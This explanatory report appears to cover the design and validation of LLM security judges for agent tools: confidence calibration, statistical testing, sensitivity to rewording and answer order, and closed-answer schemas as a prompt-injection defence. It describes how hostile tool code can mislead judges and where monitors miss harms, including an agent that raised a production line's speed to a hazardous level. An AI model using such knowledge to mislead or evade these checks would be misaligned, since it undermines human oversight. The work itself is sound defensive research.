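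Verma, who had more control over the software, switched between two programs that perform the same attention calculation, a central step in a language model. The switch changed Qwen3-8B's text on 55% of 256 mathematics problems, while repeated runs with the same program differed on less than 1%. Accuracy was 90.2% with one program and 92.6% with the other, so most changes in wording did not affect whether the answer was right. A company that runs its own judge can reduce variation by keeping both the model and the software unchanged.

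### What a confidence field is worth

Many schemas include a `confidence` field so that uncertain cases can go to a person. The judge generates this number as text, and nothing forces it to match how often the judge is right. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stated confidence usually falls between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes judges as overconfident. A rule that sends cases below 80% to a person might therefore send very few.

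More accurate models don't necessarily give more reliable confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that recent flagship models have improved at judging whether summaries are faithful. Their binary verdicts captured more of the information in their stated confidence, so a separate confidence score may add less.

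Asking a judge to be careful may not help either. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns nothing, a model with confidence $c$ should answer only if

$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%. The models almost never abstained, even with a penalty of 100. When ordinary code applied the threshold to their stated confidence, all ten models lost fewer points on the hardest test. They still scored below zero on average, so never answering would have scored better. It therefore makes sense to put the threshold in the decision code, but only after checking the confidence figures it will use.

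Token probabilities are hard to use as a measure of whether a verdict is correct. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that they rise above 0.999 in structured JSON, and that in three Qwen3.5 models wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. The paper instead estimates confidence from the judge's written checks, including whether those checks support the verdict. With GPT-4.1-mini, this method gave a right verdict higher confidence than a wrong one 72% to 91% of the time, depending on the test.

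To check calibration, a company can group verdicts by stated confidence and compare each group with its accuracy. These 100 verdicts are invented:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 85% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 15 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts:

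$$0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.085$$

A model's stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still be no help in finding mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this happens when a model always states its overall accuracy, which gives an error of zero. Here, that would mean stating 80% every time.

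The Brier score measures both problems together. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judge in the table scores 0.151, slightly better than the 0.160 it would get by stating 80% every time. Its confidence is too high but gives some information about which answers are right.

The company should put a security judge's "no" answers in a separate table, because those are the ones that can cause false allows. It should also repeat the test for each policy question. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats transferring a confidence correction from one task to another as a separate source of error.

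### Validating one policy question

To test its question about sending file contents outside the network, the company needs tools for which people have established the correct answer from the source code and observed behaviour, without seeing the judge's answer. Two people should label each tool independently, since a disagreement may reveal an unclear rule. The set should include difficult cases, such as a transfer that happens only after an error, and exclude any tools the company used while writing the prompt.

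The company then decides how much weight to give each type of error. Suppose one false allow counts as much as 50 false denies. The table applies these weights to the 200 test tools and to 1,000 tools of which only ten are forbidden, assuming the same error rates. One false deny counts as one unit.

| Rule for missing answers | 200 test tools, 50 forbidden | 1,000 tools, 10 forbidden |
|---|---|---|
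| Allow | 712 | 219 |
| Deny | 477 | 268 |
| Escalate | 462 plus 20 reviews | 169 plus 100 reviews |

When the judge's answer is missing, denying the tool leads to a smaller loss than allowing it on the test set, but not when forbidden tools are rare. If the judge refuses mainly when it reads attack code, more of the missing answers will be for forbidden tools, which favours denying. In the 1,000-tool case, escalation leads to the smallest loss if the loss from a review is less than half that from a false deny and the reviewer is always right. Anthropic's test of human reviewers is a reason to check the assumption about the reviewer too.

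Next, the company runs the judge on every tool at least five times, with caching disabled and the settings it will use in practice. Five runs can reveal that a verdict is unstable, but they are too few to show that it is stable. If a tool never receives a "no" in five runs, the 95% interval for its chance of receiving one still reaches about 45%, by Ayyagari's calculation. Repeated runs also don't add tools to the test set, so ten runs on 50 tools still cover only 50.

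Finally, the company calculates an interval around the false-allow rate. For a rate $\hat p$ among $n$ forbidden tools, the 95% Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| False allows in one run | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 50 | 18% | 10% to 31% |
| 36 of 200 | 18% | 13% to 24% |
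| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 0 of 381 | 0% | 0% to 1% |

Testing more permitted tools would not narrow this interval. To show that the false-allow rate is below 1%, the company would need to test about 381 forbidden tools and find no false allows. The result would apply only to similar tools and to the judge tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 gave contradictory answers at different rates on the same comparisons, so the company should repeat the test whenever the provider replaces the model.

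## Whether verdicts survive rewording and hostile input

The verdict on log-summary should stay the same if a company rewords the policy question, reorders the permitted answers or switches to a newer model, because these changes don't alter the facts about it. An attacker, however, may write a malicious tool's description or code to mislead the judge. The average rate of changed verdicts is a fair guide to the effect of accidental changes, but it is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker, who needs only one version that works.

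### Rewording the policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured the effect of rewording on judgements about agents' behaviour. Each model judged 200 cases under a safety policy and under rewrites with the same meaning. To allow for ordinary variation, the study subtracted the rate of change between repeated runs on identical input:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = f_{\text{rewrite}} - f_{\text{repeat}}$$

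In the three models with a significant effect, rewriting changed 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond the ordinary variation between identical runs. Moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the start changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, although the content stayed the same. Subtracting the ordinary variation matters for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each rewrite but also changed 6.8% when nothing had been rewritten. The remaining effect of 1.1% was not significant.

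*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found less sensitivity to rewording, and in a test with a pre-registered outcome, English paraphrases changed guards' verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points beyond the guards' own noise. One of those guards, TS-Guard, did change its verdicts in the *ToolRosetta* test when the same tool calls were written as Python or shell commands. A judge's verdicts may therefore survive paraphrasing but not a change of format. The two rewording studies don't necessarily conflict, because one of them moved a policy's exceptions, which changes its structure as well as its wording.

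Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how the wording of a judge's prompt affects its verdicts when it must choose from fixed labels in JSON. Six models replied to 400 harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each reply "harmful" or "not_harmful" under 12 prompts that used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. Changes in surface wording alone shifted the share judged harmful by up to 20.1 percentage points.

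Most of this variation probably came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points on those requests but by only 3.5 points on cybercrime. Zhang suggests that copyright cases are open to interpretation, for example when a reply paraphrases protected text. This supports asking narrow policy questions, because verdicts should depend less on wording when the rule leaves less to interpretation, but the experiment did not vary how narrow the question was.

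Individual verdicts can also change while the total stays steady. The average kappa between pairs of prompts was 0.62. With about 12% of replies judged harmful, that means two prompts disagreed on roughly 8% of replies. Some of this disagreement would have occurred without any rewording, since the same model also gave inconsistent verdicts in Ayyagari's repeated runs. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which prompt was right.

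### Reordering the answers and the questions

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour scores listed in certain positions. Six open-weight models scored stories, summaries and chatbot replies on a five-point scale. The researchers rotated the list of scores so that each score appeared equally often in every position. A judge with no preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B chose all positions almost equally often.

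Limiting the judge to two options did not remove its preference for one position. For Gemma-3-27B, the published measure of bias implies an average split of about 59% to 41% between the two positions, rather than an even one. For five of the six models, the bias was lowest with three or five options.

Averaging scores over ten different orders improved agreement with human ratings, mainly for the most biased judges. Three different orders achieved 70% of that improvement, while ten runs with one fixed order achieved only 8%, so repeating the same prompt doesn't correct the order bias. Telling judges to ignore the order made almost no difference.

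When one prompt contained several criteria, their order also had a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, and in the most extreme case it moved a criterion's average score by 0.8 points out of five. These tests judged text quality, and nobody has established the size of the effect for security questions. A company that asks 20 policy questions in one call could measure it by shuffling both the questions and the permitted answers on its test tools.

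### Renaming labels and fields

Changing the labels can change a judge's verdicts even when the definitions stay the same. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' scores shifted when the order of the scores or their labels changed, and recommends letters or Roman numerals instead of ordinary numbers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate the toxicity of sentences. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a seven-point scale, probably because zero looks like "neutral" instead of the middle of the range. Prompts that defined each value reduced the error.

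*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) uses a design that could separate the effect of the evidence on a judge's verdict from the judge's bias toward a particular label. It reverses which end of the scale means "good", converts the scores back, and compares the disagreement between the two versions with the disagreement between repeated runs. A company could similarly reverse its question by asking whether log-summary keeps all file contents inside the network, so that "yes" becomes the safe answer.

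Field names also become part of the text the model reads as it writes its reply. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) replaced the field name `steps` with an instruction to solve the problem step by step. The fields, their order and their permitted value types did not change. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for four of the seven models.

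| Model | `steps` in prompt and enforced schema | Instruction in enforced schema only | Instruction in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.8% |

Llama-3.2-3B lost 12 points when the prompt described one field name and the grammar forced another, a mismatch that a developer can avoid. When the new name appeared in both places, six of the seven models improved, by 3 to 14 points. The size of the effect may not carry over to security, because these are small models doing mathematics and the new name included an instruction on how to work. The risk that a field's name will change the verdict still seems relevant. A field called `is_data_theft` encourages a different answer about an accidental crash report than one called `sends_files_out`, even if the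 written question is the same.

### Changing the prompt's detail or the model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models judge whether 600 answers to difficult questions matched a verified answer. The models replied "true" or "false" in JSON, under prompts with three levels of detail and with low or medium reasoning effort. The 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort were 96.5% accurate on average, although the correct labels came partly from the judges' own consensus. The table shows how often a verdict changed when only one setting was changed.

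| What changed | All 600 answers | 47 ambiguous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detail in the prompt | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% |

An answer counted as ambiguous if fewer than 90% of the combinations agreed on it, so high rates in that column partly result from the definition. The rates also include ordinary variation between runs. Even so, replacing the model changed about twice as many ambiguous verdicts as rewriting the prompt. Most of these comparisons are between different companies' models, so an update from one version to the next might change fewer verdicts.

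Changing the prompt hardly affected the judges' accuracy, but it changed the type of error they made. With the shortest prompt, 81% of their errors were accepting wrong answers, compared with 52% with the most detailed prompt. In a security judge, the equivalent would be a shift from false allows to false denies. The type of error differed even more between models. On 124 answers that nearly all the combinations agreed about, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Another Gemini model had written the answers, which may have made Gemini 3.7 Flash more lenient. A company that compares only accuracy before and after an update could miss a rise in false allows.

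### What a closed list does to the variation

A closed list of answers removes differences in phrasing, so "Probably fine" and "I see no leak" both become "no", but it does not make the underlying judgement steadier. Suppose a judge chooses between "yes" and "no" by picking the likelier answer. If one wording of the question gives "no" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55, the judge replies "no" both times, which hides a large change. If the two wordings instead give 0.52 and 0.48, the verdict reverses although the probability has barely changed.

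*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how far the effect of rewording depends on the model's starting score. It paraphrased the text under review, not the policy, and tested six models that label text safe or unsafe. Paraphrasing changed fewer than 1% of labels on texts a model had confidently rated safe, 24% to 83% on texts with middling scores, and 36% to 75% on texts confidently rated unsafe. Some of these percentages suggest very small groups (83.33% is five in six, for example), so the exact rates for unsafe texts mean little. Still, testing robustness mainly on harmless tools could be misleading, because their verdicts may hardly ever change.

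The experiments by Zhang and by Vaugrante and Hagendorff used only closed answers, so they can't show whether prose verdicts would have varied more. They do show that answers chosen from a closed list still vary considerably. A company can detect some of this variation by running the judge with several wordings and answer orders, and can send a tool to a person for review if the verdicts differ.

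### What a closed answer keeps out

Closed answers have a clearer advantage when the material is hostile. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that a model reads, in the hope that the model will follow it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to limit the damage that don't rely on the model resisting it.

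One of their examples is an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files and emails them to an accounting department. If the agent reads every file itself, a malicious file could make it send other documents. In the safer design, a separate model without tools reads each file and returns only true or false to indicate whether it contains an invoice. A malicious file can then only cause that model to count it as an invoice.

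The log-summary schema restricts the judge in the same way. Its 27 possible replies carry at most

$$\log_2 27 \approx 4.8 \text{ bits}$$

of information. That leaves no room for a sentence, a web address or a password, so text from the tool's source code can't pass through the verdict to another model.

For this protection to hold, the schema must forbid extra fields, as the last line of the log-summary schema does. The decision code must also keep malformed replies away from other models, because a reply that broke the format could contain any text. The judge must have no tools of its own. Each tool under review needs a separate call, because text in one tool could otherwise influence the verdict on another.

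An explanation or a quoted line of evidence in the judge's output can carry hostile text from the input to whatever reads the verdict. A designer may still want quotations because they let a program check a finding, as in the study of malicious skill files. The quoted text can then go to the checking program and to a human reviewer, but not to an agent that can act on it.

A listed value can still be wrong. In the invoice example, a wrong value gains an attacker little, since the attacker could have sent a real invoice. With a security judge, wrong values are all an attacker needs, because three answers of "no" get the tool approved. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, concludes that judges can be manipulated.

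Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state a stricter principle, that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any harmful action once a model has read it. A judge whose approval installs a tool doesn't meet this standard on its own. The company would also have to limit what an approved tool can do, for instance by running log-summary without network access.

### A defensive prompt for reviewing code

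Designers can also instruct the judge to distrust what it reads. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o with such a prompt to find cryptographic flaws in Python programs written by language models. The prompt told the judge to consider only what the executable code does, and not to treat comments or reassuring variable names such as `secure_key` as evidence of security. The judge also had to copy the relevant lines for every flaw it reported and answer "unknown" if the evidence was insufficient.

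The researchers checked the judge's findings on 210 programs against expert-vetted answers. Accuracy was about 86%, precision 87% and recall 85%. They did not run the judge without the defensive rules, so they could not measure how much those rules help. The programs came from ordinary coding models, not from people trying to fool a reviewer, so the audit did not test the judge on deliberately misleading code.

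The published prompt and schema contradict each other on the most cautious answer. The prompt instructs the judge to answer "unknown", but the schema permits only true, false or null in that field. The judge could not give that answer with the schema enforced, and a strict program would reject it without enforcement. The judge must also quote lines for every finding, including missing authentication, but missing code has no lines to quote. By the published counts, encryption without authentication made up about a quarter of all findings.

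An instruction to ignore comments works only if the model follows it. A company could instead use an ordinary program to delete the comments and replace the variable names with neutral ones before the judge sees the code.

### Reading structured data

A good security judge needs more than resistance to manipulation. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guardrails on more than 1,000 records of agents calling tools. The records cover 12 kinds of risk, from prompt injection and privacy leaks to mismatched interfaces. Wang and Gao used some of these records to compare Jev with generative judges.

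Performance correlated strongly with scores on tests of structured data handling (0.79) and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. The general-purpose models consistently outperformed the specialised guardrails. Chen and colleagues conclude that skill with structures such as JSON matters more for this task than safety training.

The correlation is plausible, because a judge that misreads the arguments of a tool call can't tell what the call does. But it covers at most 20 models, and a generally stronger model may be better at both tasks without one skill causing the other. It also concerns reading structured data, so it isn't evidence that replying in JSON improves or harms verdicts.

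### Harms that no question covers

A judge can withstand rewording and attacks, answer each policy question correctly, and still fail to flag a dangerous action. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for judging records of agents' actions, describes an agent that raised an assembly line's speed setting from 5 to 8 after a user asked it to speed up the line. The tool calls were legitimate and the update succeeded, but the faster line was a physical hazard. The method missed it, and the paper attributes such misses to the lack of any visible sign of attack.

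The three log-summary questions would miss it too. The agent sent no files out, ran no downloaded code and read no credentials, so the correct answer to each is "no", and the decision code would allow the action. Testing the questions individually would not reveal the problem, because the judge answered each one correctly. A list can also omit a dangerous combination of permitted steps, like those in ToolGuardian.

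*LPG* (2026) tested how three models judge unsafe cases when the relevant rule is missing from their list of safety policies. For each unsafe case, the researchers removed only the rules that it broke, which made "safe" the correct answer under the remaining list. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% with thinking on. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guardrail, did so in 36%.

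A high figure is good if the company wants the judge to apply only the written policy, but bad if it hopes the judge will notice dangers that the policy's author forgot. Thinking made Qwen follow the list more closely, so it was less likely to object to a harm outside it. A company also can't rely on the models to recognize danger without written rules. When the researchers removed every policy, F1 fell below 6% for all three models because they labelled nearly everything safe.

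A company could add a broader question, such as "Does the tool do anything that its description does not mention?", and send every "yes" to a person. This would catch log-summary's crash report regardless of where the data went. But it would also flag many harmless details and bring back some of the vagueness that fixed questions remove. It would not catch the assembly-line case, where the agent did exactly what the user asked.

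Alternatively, an ordinary program could list what a tool can do, such as opening network connections, deleting files or changing machine settings, and the decision code could require a person's approval for any ability that no policy question covers. If no question covered the speed of a production line, an agent able to change it would need approval even if every answer was "no". A gap in the question list would then lead to a review instead of an automatic approval, although the program would still miss abilities it did not recognise.
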